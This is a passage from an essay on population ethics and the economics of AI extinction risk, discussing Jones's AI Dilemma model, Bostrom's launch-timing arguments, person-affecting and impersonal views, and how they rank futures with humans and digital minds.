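People might also accept some risk to become richer. The economist Charles Jones examines this in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He imagines a planner who wants to maximise expected welfare and decides how much AI to use.

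In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for every year it runs. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. For every year ahead, running AI for another year means an expected loss of 1 percent of a year of life and a gain of 10 percent of a year's consumption. The planner would therefore keep AI running until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, a point people approach as they get richer.

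How soon they reach it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. The planner then runs AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never turns AI on, whether gamma is 1, 2 or 3. Jones says he made up both levels of risk to illustrate the trade-off.

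When gamma is above 1, welfare has an upper limit. If gamma is 2 and average American consumption today counts as 1, a person who consumes *c* has a yearly welfare of 7 − 1/*c*, with death counted as 0. An average American now has a welfare of 6. A singularity, which here means infinite consumption, would raise that to 7, an increase of only a sixth.

If the economy would otherwise not grow, that gain would justify a risk of at most about 14 percent. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, so people would get closer to the ceiling anyway. In his second model, this growth halves the gain from AI, so the planner accepts a risk of only 7.1 percent in return for infinite wealth.

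The answer changes if AI lengthens life. In the same model, people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year without AI, and AI might halve it, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With Jones's discount rate of 1 percent, the longer life is worth a third more, which justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction even if nobody gets any richer. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction as "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive. Extra years therefore don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

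The working paper gives these cut-offs, the highest one-off risks of extinction that the planner would accept.

| Gamma | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite wealth, same mortality | Infinite wealth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 1 or lower, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction for a chance at infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

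Jones's planner cares about everyone who will be alive, including people born later, so this isn't strictly the narrow comparison. But his formula depends only on the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate, which he sets at 1 percent. The table therefore also gives the right cut-offs for a planner who counts only existing people and discounts their future at 1 percent a year. The two planners' cut-offs differ when Jones gives the future more weight. With gamma at 2, his cut-off for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't change mortality, because a long and prosperous future is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30 to 91 percent, partly because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever, which doesn't count as a benefit for a planner who counts only existing people.

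Houlden (2024) summarises and extends Jones's analysis for non-economists in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. He adds safety research, which Jones leaves out, and assumes 2 percent growth when AI is switched off. That growth makes running AI less worthwhile, and in one case it cuts the best length of time to run it from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tries a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from AI from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause slightly reduces welfare, because people get rich later, but in the most favourable one it raises the value of the future by more than 3 percent. He also calculated the best length for a pause, but his original results understate the case for one. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, and the corrected version recommends pausing in some cases where the original didn't.

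Bostrom and Jones both find high risks from AI tolerable, mainly because they assume it would make people live much longer. The planner in Jones's model is cautious about taking risks for greater wealth, but accepts much higher risks if AI saves lives. Someone who doubts that AI would extend life much, or who doesn't especially want to live for centuries, should accept much lower risks than either model implies.

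### Medicine without AI

Bostrom assumes that people would live only 40 more years without superintelligence, which in effect means assuming that medicine will do little to slow ageing within their lifetimes. Medicine could slow it a great deal, with or without specialised AI.

Suppose existing people have a chance *s* of getting their 1,400 years without superintelligence. Their life expectancy without it is (1 − *s*) × 40 + *s* × 1,400. A 20 percent chance raises that life expectancy from 40 years to 312 and lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97 percent to 78 percent. A 50 percent chance lowers the limit to 49 percent. Brain preservation would also raise life expectancy without superintelligence, and so lower the limit, if it worked and people used it.

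Bostrom acknowledges the point and models it. In one example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then accept a 50-year wait for a safer launch, because no more people would die during it than would now die during a delay of under ten years. In another version, the death rate drops to its post-AI level as soon as developers can build superintelligence. The best pause gets longer, but usually not dramatically, partly because safety work brings most of its gains early and partly because he discounts the future. With a lower discount rate and a high initial risk, the pause can be very long.

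He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though, which is a serious gap in a paper with so many other numbers. He says only that it is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. He also thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise the death rate at first than to lower it, because new drugs need long trials and new weapons may not. That would be a reason for a shorter pause. Much therefore depends on whether biology or AI advances faster, and the answer is an assumption in the models.

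### A chance that everyone dies

In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. This makes two very different scenarios equivalent in the model. In one, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97 percent of people are certain to die, and the remaining 240 million live for 1,400 years. If the victims are a random sample, each person has the same prospects in both cases.

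Nearly everyone would regard the second as an atrocity. That seems to count against the first as well, which is worse in one respect because it will probably leave nobody alive, whereas the 240 million survivors of the second could have children and rebuild.

When a reader raised this objection, Bostrom replied that killing a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are equally good. He added that a lottery which equalises people's chances still leaves them with very unequal lives, which some people object to. Both replies are reasonable, but neither defends the model itself, because they rely on a moral distinction between acts and a concern for equality that the model leaves out.

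Jones sees the same problem in his own work. His planner treats the death of 10 percent of people as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each individual has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. He notes that many people instinctively see the two as different, and that following this instinct could lead to lower cut-offs. A standard that adds up the prospects of existing people can't reflect that instinct, because it leaves out the people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

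In both models, death is also the worst thing that can happen to anyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned AI might not kill everybody, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. But survivors could also have lives worse than death. If failure gave each existing person 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the tolerable chance of failure in the now-or-never model would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

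### Caring about what comes after

Existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. Haggstrom thinks ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. A defender of the model could reply that these people are confused about what they really want. Haggstrom calls that reply paternalistic, and he rejects a paternalism that offers people a very long life in exchange for a 95 percent chance that everyone is killed.

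Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait. But her grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. They can cancel only between relatives who are already alive. Nothing similar offsets concern for great-grandchildren who don't exist yet, or for the world going on at all.

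Even a little of this concern can make a large difference. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The launch that maximises existing people's life expectancy comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19 percent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations would wait about ten years longer, which would cut the risk by two-thirds, to about 6 percent.

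In the now-or-never model, a weaker preference for humanity's survival lowers the risk a person would accept by less. Someone who values humanity's survival as much as 40 good years of her own life would still accept a risk of up to 94 percent. If she values it as much as 1,400 years, the limit is 49 percent. Whether satisfying her wish for humanity to survive makes her own life go better depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists of good experiences, humanity's fate after her death does not affect her welfare, though she may care more about that fate than about her welfare.

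Haggstrom calls Bostrom's disclaimer about later generations a "deniability clause". He holds researchers responsible for what they choose to study first, especially if misaligned AI may arrive before they publish the follow-up.

Bostrom replied to similar complaints from other readers that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting standard is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might still be one part of a better view, and that complicated ethical questions are easier to handle one part at a time. He pointed out that several of his earlier papers work out the consequences of the impersonal view, and that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

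This is a fair defence of studying the question but a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which Bostrom states without any such condition in the paper's conclusions. Governments do neglect the distant future, but they also plan for climate change and nuclear waste, so they give later generations some weight. A government that gave them even a little might refuse to risk the existence of all of them to give its citizens longer lives.

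### Old and young

People alive now have an average of 40 years left to live, but the number varies widely from person to person. If the gain is 1,400 years, this variation hardly affects the now-or-never limit. The limit is 99 percent for someone with 10 years left and 96 percent for someone with 60. The variation matters much more if the gain is 20 years, when the limits are 67 and 25 percent.

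Age matters much more when people can wait, because the waiting rule depends on a person's own chance of dying in the near future. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, an old person with a 5 percent chance of dying each year should want to launch after about four years, at a risk of 32 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch. Waiting puts her in no extra danger, so if long life is all she wants from superintelligence, she should wait until her death rate has risen noticeably with age.

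The average death rate in the model is also too high for the next few years. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but only about 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is under 0.8 percent. The difference arises because the model applies the same rate at every age, while most real deaths occur in old age. With a constant rate of 0.8 percent, the best wait in the 50 percent case would be almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The best wait for existing people is probably between these two figures, because their death rate will rise as they age. The model therefore exaggerates how much they would lose from a short delay.

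Bostrom accepts that different groups' interests conflict. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable, secure people. Jones's model supports this for the poor, because in it a year of life is worth less relative to extra consumption for someone who has very little.

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for an earlier launch, but that depends on who counts as worse off. The old get priority if being worse off means having few years left, and the young if it means having lived few years so far. Bostrom tests the second idea by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the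 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He prefers to compare whole lifespans, which in rich countries also tends to favour older people, because the young can expect decades of medical progress to lengthen their lives.

The strongest prioritarian case for delay rests on the idea that about 70 years make a full life, after which further years add little. On this view, an early launch would endanger the young, who haven't yet had their share, for the sake of years that hardly matter. Bostrom replies that old age now often brings pain, loneliness and failing abilities, and that these, rather than age itself, make extra years less attractive. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that very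 old people value their lives, but weak evidence of how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

The argument from the worse off also assumes they would get the treatment. Suppose a launch succeeded but only a tenth of humanity got the 1,400 years, while everyone else's life expectancy stayed the same. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the now-or-never rule would still allow a risk of up to 77 percent. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years, so even a 1 percent risk would be a loss to them.

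## People who would exist in only one of the futures

The 8 billion people alive now appear in every row of the table, so we can ask which future is best for each of them. We can't do this for later humans, because almost none of them would be born in both the no-AI future and the shared future, though each contains a trillion of them.

### Different futures, different people

Everyone grows from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as…*, a dialogue between two versions of himself, Holden Karnofsky points out that any difference between two worlds will spread until it changes which sperm fertilise which eggs. In his example, a world that limits climate change will eventually contain completely different people from a world that doesn't.

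Advanced AI would change where people work, when they move house and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Babies conceived in the first weeks after the two futures diverge might be the same in both. But each child who exists in only one future grows up to affect the lives of classmates and colleagues and to have children of her own, so the differences multiply. Some decades later, almost nobody being born would exist in both futures.

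In the philosopher Derek Parfit's best-known case, which Elliott Thornley discusses in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, a woman can have a child now, or wait and have a different child who will be better off. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, and her child's life is worth living, he can't say that waiting would have been better for him, because he would never have existed. The non-identity problem is that her choice seems wrong, yet it's hard to find anyone it harmed.

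Suppose AI leads to a dull, unequal future in which later humans get 20 good life-years each, compared with 70 in the no-AI future. Somebody born into it in 2150 can't blame the companies that built AI for the 50-year difference, because without AI she would never have been born, and her life is worth living. Similarly, if a government bans AI, people born in the no-AI future can't complain that the ban deprived them of the 200 good life-years that later humans get in the shared future, because those years would have gone to other people.

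### Better for nobody

Thornley also discusses the problem in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, posted on an online forum under the name EJT (2024). There, Thornley derives the problem from two claims. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it's better for some person, and the second is that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing.

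Each claim sounds plausible, but they are hard to accept together. If the digital minds in the mixed future are all different from those in the replacement future, the mixed future is worse for nobody, because existing people get 5 good life-years in both. It follows that the mixed future isn't worse, even though 100 trillion of its minds have lives at −50.

The claim that better outcomes must be better for somebody has another problem. Matthew Rendall, a reader of EJT's post, cites an argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin. If we could create either three people with a welfare of 50 each, or three different people with 40, 50 and 60, many of us would prefer the equal outcome, even though it isn't better for any particular person.

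The usual argument that existing can't be better for someone than never existing has two steps. If existing were better for her, never existing would have been worse for her, and nothing can be worse for someone who doesn't exist. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject the first step. They think existing can be better for a person who does exist, even though never existing would not have been worse for her, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

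If existing can be better for someone than never existing, each digital mind in the replacement future is better off for having been created. That could make the replacement future better than the empty one, and perhaps better than the no-AI future too. If existing can't be better for someone, creating those minds did nothing for them, and the replacement and empty futures are equally good for everyone whose interests we can compare. The person born in 2150 has no complaint on either view, since nobody thinks her life is worse for her than never existing. A third view is that existing can be worse for someone than never existing, but never better. This would count the miserable minds in the mixed future against it, but, as EJT notes, anyone who holds this view has to explain why existing can be worse but not better.

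### Narrow and wide views

Philosophers who want to keep some version of the person-affecting idea disagree about Parfit's case. On narrow views, the woman is permitted to have the worse-off child, and Thornley observes that a growing number of philosophers accept this verdict. Bostrom's standard is narrow because it counts only existing people. It ranks the shared future first, the no-AI future second and the other three equal last. The ranking is the same whether later humans get 20 good life-years or 200.

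On wide views, the woman should wait, because we should compare the two possible children roughly as if they were the same child. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham develops such a view, which pairs people in one outcome with different people in another. He designed it to solve the non-identity problem and several of Parfit's other puzzles.

A simple wide view would pair the trillion later humans in the no-AI future with the trillion in the shared future, who have 130 more good life-years each. Existing people also gain, so the shared future is better. For the replacement future, it would pair the later humans with a trillion of the digital minds, who have 10 good life-years each, compared with the humans' 70. Existing people also lose, so the replacement future is worse than the no-AI future. The other 999 trillion digital minds are additions and count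 neither for nor against it. The verdict would reverse if the digital minds had 200 good life-years each, because the trillion in the pairing would gain 130 trillion good life-years in total, while existing people would lose only 0.28 trillion.

### Neutral additions

Both kinds of view usually include the idea that adding happy people makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If we decline to create someone, nobody is worse off. But Karnofsky asks us to imagine learning that a thousand years ago somebody made a great sacrifice to save our ancestors' lives. Most of us are glad to exist, and we might well count our own lives among the good that person did.

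Broome argues that neutrality leads to conclusions that few of its supporters would want. The table adapts Mogensen's presentation of the argument, leaving out the trillion later humans. In it, humanity either ends with the people now alive or has one more generation, which consists of the same 8 billion people whenever it exists.

| Version of the no-AI future | 8 billion existing people | One more generation |
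|---|---|---|
| A | 40 each | none |
| B | 40 each | 10 each |
| C | 40 each | 40 each |
| D | 30 each | 30 each |
| E | 50 each | 10 each |

If "neutral" means that adding happy people leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, then B and C are both exactly as good as A, and so as good as each other. But C is plainly better than B, because they contain the same people and the extra generation has 40 good life-years each in C and only 10 in B.

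Supporters of neutrality therefore say that the larger population is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor equally good. This avoids the contradiction, but Broome takes the argument further. D is better than B, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. By neutrality, B isn't worse than A. If D were worse than A, B would be worse still, so D can't be worse than A. Yet every existing person has 10 fewer good life-years in D than in A, and the only thing that offsets this loss is the addition of a supposedly neutral generation.

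Gains can disappear in the same way. Existing people get 10 more good life-years in E than in A. But C is better than E, because it has more welfare and distributes it equally. By neutrality, C isn't better than A, so E isn't better than A either. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it neutralises other changes too.

Greedy neutrality can even cancel out the harm of everyone alive today dying early. Suppose that in a variant of the no-AI future, existing people get only 5 good life-years each, as in the empty future, but the trillion later people get 140 each instead of 70. Most people would agree that the variant is better than the original no-AI future, because 8 billion people lose 35 years each while a trillion gain 70. But the variant is just the empty future with happy people added, so neutrality implies that it isn't better than the empty future. The original no-AI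 future is worse than the variant, so it isn't better than the empty future either, although everyone alive today would live much longer in it.

Broome finds it compelling that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad, so he rejects neutrality. Rabinowicz, Frick and Nebel think we may reasonably give up that principle instead. But Broome points out that people liked neutrality because it seemed to let them ignore population size when making decisions, and they can't do that if neutrality is kept in its greedy form.

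### Happy lives and miserable ones

Hardly anyone is neutral about creating people whose lives will be miserable. The procreation asymmetry is the view that adding a life with negative wellbeing makes an outcome worse, while adding one with positive wellbeing makes it neither better nor worse.

Critics say that the asymmetry favours extinction. Some of the billions of future people will surely be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them, and the happiness of the rest does not count in favour of creating them, it would be better to have no more children. In Karnofsky's version, humanity has a 99 percent chance of a vast flourishing civilisation and a 1 percent chance of an equally vast dystopia, and the asymmetry seems to imply that we should hope humanity ends now.

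Mogensen replies that the critics rely on the principle that bad plus neutral equals bad, which supporters of the asymmetry have strong reason to reject. His argument can be applied to the mixed future. By neutrality, the empty future isn't better than one with a thousand trillion digital minds that each have a welfare of 1. Raising nine-tenths of those minds to 10 and lowering the rest to −50 gives the mixed future. The gains total 8,100 trillion good life-years and the losses total 5,100 trillion. If the gains outweigh the losses, the mixed future is better than the one where every mind had 1, so the empty future can't be better than the mixed one. Someone who gives suffering extra weight could deny that the gains are large enough here. Mogensen's own example involves a smaller loss, with one person dropping from 1 to −1 while another rises from 1 to 5.

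So a supporter of the asymmetry doesn't have to welcome human extinction, but may have trouble explaining why it would be bad, because greedy neutrality could also cancel the value of human survival.

Mogensen finds a similar mistake in David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar thinks the pain in a life is a disadvantage compared with never existing, while the pleasure is no advantage, so anyone who ever suffers would have been better off never existing. But he also says that a mildly pleasant life without suffering is no worse than never existing. A life with a little pain and much more pleasure seems better than that mildly pleasant life, so it can't be worse than never existing.

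The best-known defence of the asymmetry is Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Frick argues that our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on their existence, and denies that there is always a reason to have more welfare. Promises work in a similar way. You have a reason to keep a promise you have made, and a reason not to make one that you will break, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them.

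Frick adds that if we choose which of two people to create, we have a reason to choose the one whose life will go better. This gives the wide answer to Parfit's case. Applied to later humans, it supports the shared future over the no-AI future, since a trillion of them will exist in either. But their welfare alone gives us no reason to prefer either future to the empty future.

*Against conditional beneficence*, an online post, calls Frick's paper widely regarded as the best existing defence of the asymmetry but accuses him of switching between two meanings of "state-regarding reasons", the kind of reason he wants to replace. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise his account, though they find it more plausible than its predecessors. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, instead bases all reasons on what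 particular individuals could say for or against an act. On his view, the happiness in a possible life can justify creating it without requiring anyone to do so.

### How an added option changes the ranking

The philosopher Tomi Francis has an argument against neutrality that EJT considers a real challenge. In his example, a hundred people already exist and three outcomes are possible. In *Alone*, they have a welfare of 40 each and nobody else is born. In *Equal*, ten billion others are born and everyone has a welfare of 41. In *Unequal*, the same ten billion are born with a welfare of 100 each, while the original hundred have 40 each.

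*Equal* seems better than *Alone*, because the hundred people gain and the ten billion newcomers have good lives. *Unequal* seems better than *Equal*, because the newcomers gain a great deal while the hundred lose only slightly. So *Unequal* should be better than *Alone*. *Unequal* differs from *Alone* only by including the ten billion happy newcomers, so adding them must be an improvement.

Defenders of neutrality can reply that whether one outcome is better than another depends on what else is available. *Equal* is better than *Alone* if those are the only options. But if *Unequal* is also available, *Equal* harms the ten billion, who could have had 100 instead of 41, and is no longer better than *Alone*. In the technical sense used here, an option harms someone if another available option would have left her better off.

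A view that ranks futures by how little harm they do can reverse the order of the no-AI and shared futures. Suppose the same digital minds would exist in the shared and replacement futures. Each would have 10 good life-years in the shared future and 11 in the replacement future, where there would be no humans to share resources with. The table shows the total harm in trillions of good life-years.

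| Future | No-AI and shared available | Replacement available too |
|---|---|---|
| No-AI | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Shared | 0 | 1,000 |
| Replacement | not available | 11.2 |

With only two options, the shared future harms nobody, while the no-AI future gives each existing person 1,360 fewer good life-years. Once the replacement future is available, every digital mind in the shared future is one good life-year worse off than it could have been. The shared future drops from first place to last, and the no-AI future comes first. Later humans don't affect the totals, because each exists in only one of the futures. On this view, a company that made the replacement future possible, while promising never to choose it, would have made the shared future worse than the no-AI future.

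EJT thinks this technical notion of harm is too broad. If you could give a stranger nothing, £10 or £11, and you give her £10, you harm her in the technical sense but hardly in the ordinary one. Frick has come to accept that rankings can depend on which options are available. In the earlier table, he would say that B isn't worse than A when those are the only options. He would say B is worse than A if D is also available, because B is then unjust to the extra generation, who could have had 30 good life-years instead of 10. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also come about without anyone choosing them, as might happen in a race between AI companies, and then there is no set of options for the ranking to depend on.

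### Thornley's dilemma

Defenders can also concede that it may be better to create happy people, and better still to create happier ones, but maintain that we are allowed not to. Thornley's main argument is against these views about what is permissible.

Suppose we can create either Amy, with a barely good life at welfare level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at 100. On a narrow view, we may do either. Now add the option of creating both, with mediocre lives at 10 each. If we may still create Amy alone, we may leave her at 1 even though creating both would be better for her, give one extra person a good life and make everybody equally well off. If we may create both, we may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add Amy. Even a view that simply adds up welfare wouldn't permit that. And if creating Bobby alone is the only permissible choice, adding an option that would be wrong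 to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares this last result to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, Morgenbesser orders apple. When the waiter returns to say there is also cherry, he replies that in that case he'll have the blueberry. In the comments on EJT's post, MichaelStJules objects that Morgenbesser has no reason to change his mind, whereas someone with a narrow view does. In the paper, Thornley considers what that reason could be. It can't be for Amy's sake, because her life would have been good and now she won't be born. If it were for Bobby's sake, we would also have had to create him when there were only two options.

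Wide views avoid this problem because they require us to create Bobby from the start, but they have trouble when the choices come in sequence. If we first decide whether to create Amy and later whether to create Bobby, we seem free in each decision, taken alone, to create the person or not. So it seems we may create Amy and later decline to create Bobby, although choosing the same result in a single decision would be wrong. Thornley imagines a lever for each decision and asks why tying the levers together should make it wrong to pull both.

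Digital minds could replace humans through two separate decisions. A society might create a trillion digital minds with 10 good life-years each, and decades later its humans might decide not to have a trillion descendants who would have had 70 each. On a permissive wide view, neither decision is wrong, though it would be wrong to choose the minds over the descendants in a single decision. On a stricter wide view, creating the minds would oblige people to have the descendants later. It's hard to say for whose sake. The minds already exist, so it wouldn't be for theirs, and if people owed it to the descendants, they would owe it whether or not anyone had created the minds.

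MichaelStJules replies that we should judge whole plans before we begin. Any plan that ends with only Amy is then wrong, because we could still create only Bobby. Once Amy exists, that is no longer possible, so we may decline to create Bobby, and any mistake was made earlier. Thornley answers that permissibility then still depends on whether someone has tied the levers together. MichaelStJules accepts this and doesn't find it very objectionable. Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley responds that if we had four buttons, for Amy, Bobby, both and neither, Risberg's suggestion would allow us to press the one for Amy alone, which few supporters of wide views would want.

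Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, doubts that a person-affecting view has to say what is best for possible people. He thinks people can reasonably care mainly about those who exist or certainly will, as long as they give possible people minimal consideration. Creating Amy when it would have been easy to create Bobby fails to show that consideration, but waiting 15 years for a happier child may be too much to ask. By Gloor's standard, it would be wrong for developers to create miserable digital minds when they could easily create happy ones. The standard is much less help in ranking the shared future against the no-AI future, because it leaves largely open how much the good lives in either should count.

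Digital minds would also make it harder to say who counts as an existing person. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases in which one person divides into two to argue that person-affecting views either face problems like those of their impersonal rivals or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Copying emulated minds could produce many such cases. If engineers scanned someone alive today and ran a thousand copies, defenders of a narrow view would have to decide whether the copies' welfare belonged to the person scanned or to a thousand new people. The running example avoids this question only because it treats every digital mind as merely possible.

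## Total, average and critical-level views applied to the five futures

Applying an impersonal view doesn't require deciding who counts as an existing person, but these views differ in how they combine the welfare of everyone who would exist to rank the futures.

Three of them are simple enough to calculate. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives a formula for each. If *N* is the number of individuals in a future and *A* is their average welfare, the value of the future is

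- *N* × *A* on the total view
- *A* on the average view
- *N* × (*A* − *c*) on the critical-level view

The *c* in the last formula is the critical level, a fixed positive amount of welfare that a life must exceed for adding it to improve the outcome. If *c* is 15, a life with a welfare of 20 adds 5 to the value of a future. A life with a welfare of 10 subtracts 5, even though it is good for whoever lives it.

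The table gives each future's value under the three views, with its rank in brackets. Totals and critical-level values are in trillions of good life-years.

| Future | Total | Average | Critical level of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI | 70 (4th) | 69.8 (1st) | 55 (1st) |
| Shared | 10,211 (1st) | 10.2 (2nd) | −4,804 (3rd) |
| Replacement | 10,000 (2nd) | 10.0 (3rd) | −5,000 (4th) |
| Mixed | 4,000 (3rd) | 4.0 (5th) | −11,000 (5th) |
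| Empty | 0.04 (5th) | 5.0 (4th) | 0.04 (2nd) |

The last column subtracts 15 only for each later human and digital mind. The 8 billion existing people appear in every future, so subtracting 15 for each of them too would lower every figure by 0.12 trillion and leave the order unchanged.

On all three views, the shared future is better than the replacement future, the replacement future is better than the mixed one, and the no-AI future is better than the empty one. The views differ on how the no-AI future compares with the futures that contain digital minds. On the total view, even the mixed future is better than the no-AI future. On the average view, the no-AI future is better than the shared future, although every human in the shared future has more welfare than any human in the no-AI one. With a critical level of 15, even the empty future is better than the shared one.

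### Quantity and the repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The view implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit illustrated such lives by imagining people who never suffer but have nothing except muzak and potatoes.

AI would make this kind of population much easier to produce. Suppose each digital mind in the replacement future had a welfare of 0.1, equal to about five good weeks of human life, instead of 10. The total would be 100 trillion, still more than the 70 trillion in the no-AI future. Even if every later human had 7,000 good life-years instead of 70, engineers could produce a larger total by making a little over 70 times as many of these minds.

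Some philosophers accept the conclusion and keep the total view. They can point out that people are bad at imagining very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is, by definition, worth living. Baker (2024) notes that many others think a theory must avoid both this conclusion and its negative counterpart, the claim that for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.

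Another response is to keep adding up welfare but give each life two scores, one for higher goods and one for lower ones. Mogensen calls this lexical total utilitarianism. It ranks populations by their sum of higher goods and uses the lower goods only to break ties. If human lives contain some of the higher goods and the digital minds have only simple pleasures, no number of digital minds can make the replacement future better than the no-AI one. But if each digital mind had even a small amount of the higher goods, a thousand trillion of them could again make the replacement future better. The view also requires us to sacrifice any amount of simple pleasure for the slightest gain in the higher goods, which is hard to accept if the line between them is blurred.

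The mixed future is close to what Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the very repugnant conclusion. This is the conclusion that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives that are barely worth living. He points out that someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could accept the ordinary repugnant conclusion and still reject this one. The happy minds in the mixed future have a welfare of 10, so they are better off than Parfit's potato eaters, but the total view would give the same verdict if their welfare were 0.1 and there were enough of them.

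### Averages and mere addition

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, because the average of any number of lives at 0.1 is still 0.1, which is below 69.8. But it conflicts with the mere addition principle, which Greaves defines roughly as the claim that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make an outcome worse.

Before anyone creates digital minds in the shared future, its humans have an average of about 210 good life-years each. If engineers then create a thousand trillion digital minds with 10 good life-years each, the average drops to 10.2. On the average view, the future loses about 95 percent of its value, even though no human gains or loses anything and the digital minds have good lives.

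Greaves says many people are willing, on reflection, to give up the mere addition principle. Parfit himself told Arrhenius he doubted it in cases where the newcomers would be much worse off than everyone else. The average view also implies that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, which is much harder to accept. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the sadistic conclusion.

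Suppose somebody adds one of two groups of digital minds to the no-AI future. A thousand trillion minds with a welfare of 10 would lower the average from 69.8 to about 10. Half a trillion minds with a welfare of −50 would lower it only to about 30. So on the average view, adding the miserable minds would be better.

The figures in the running example cover only existing people's *remaining* welfare, but Greaves defines these views in terms of lifetime welfare. If each existing person has already had about 30 good years, the average in the empty future rises from 5 to 35 and overtakes the shared future's average, which barely changes. Those years add the same amount to every total, so the total view's ranking doesn't change.

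### Choosing a critical level

A positive critical level blocks the repugnant conclusion in its original form. If *c* is 15, each life with a welfare of 0.1 counts as a loss, so adding more such lives makes the outcome worse. A positive critical level also favours long, unbroken lives. As Mogensen notes, one life with a welfare of 10 is better on this view than two lives of 5 each, because we subtract the critical level once instead of twice.

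The ranking depends heavily on where we set the level.

| Comparison | The future with digital minds is better if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| Mixed and no-AI | 3.9 |
| Replacement and no-AI | 9.9 |
| Shared and no-AI | 10.1 |
| Shared and empty | 10.2 |

Someone who sets *c* at 9 will agree with the total view that the replacement future is better than the no-AI future, but someone who sets it at 11 will think even the shared future is worse than the empty one. Few people have an opinion about welfare levels precise enough to choose between 9 and 11.

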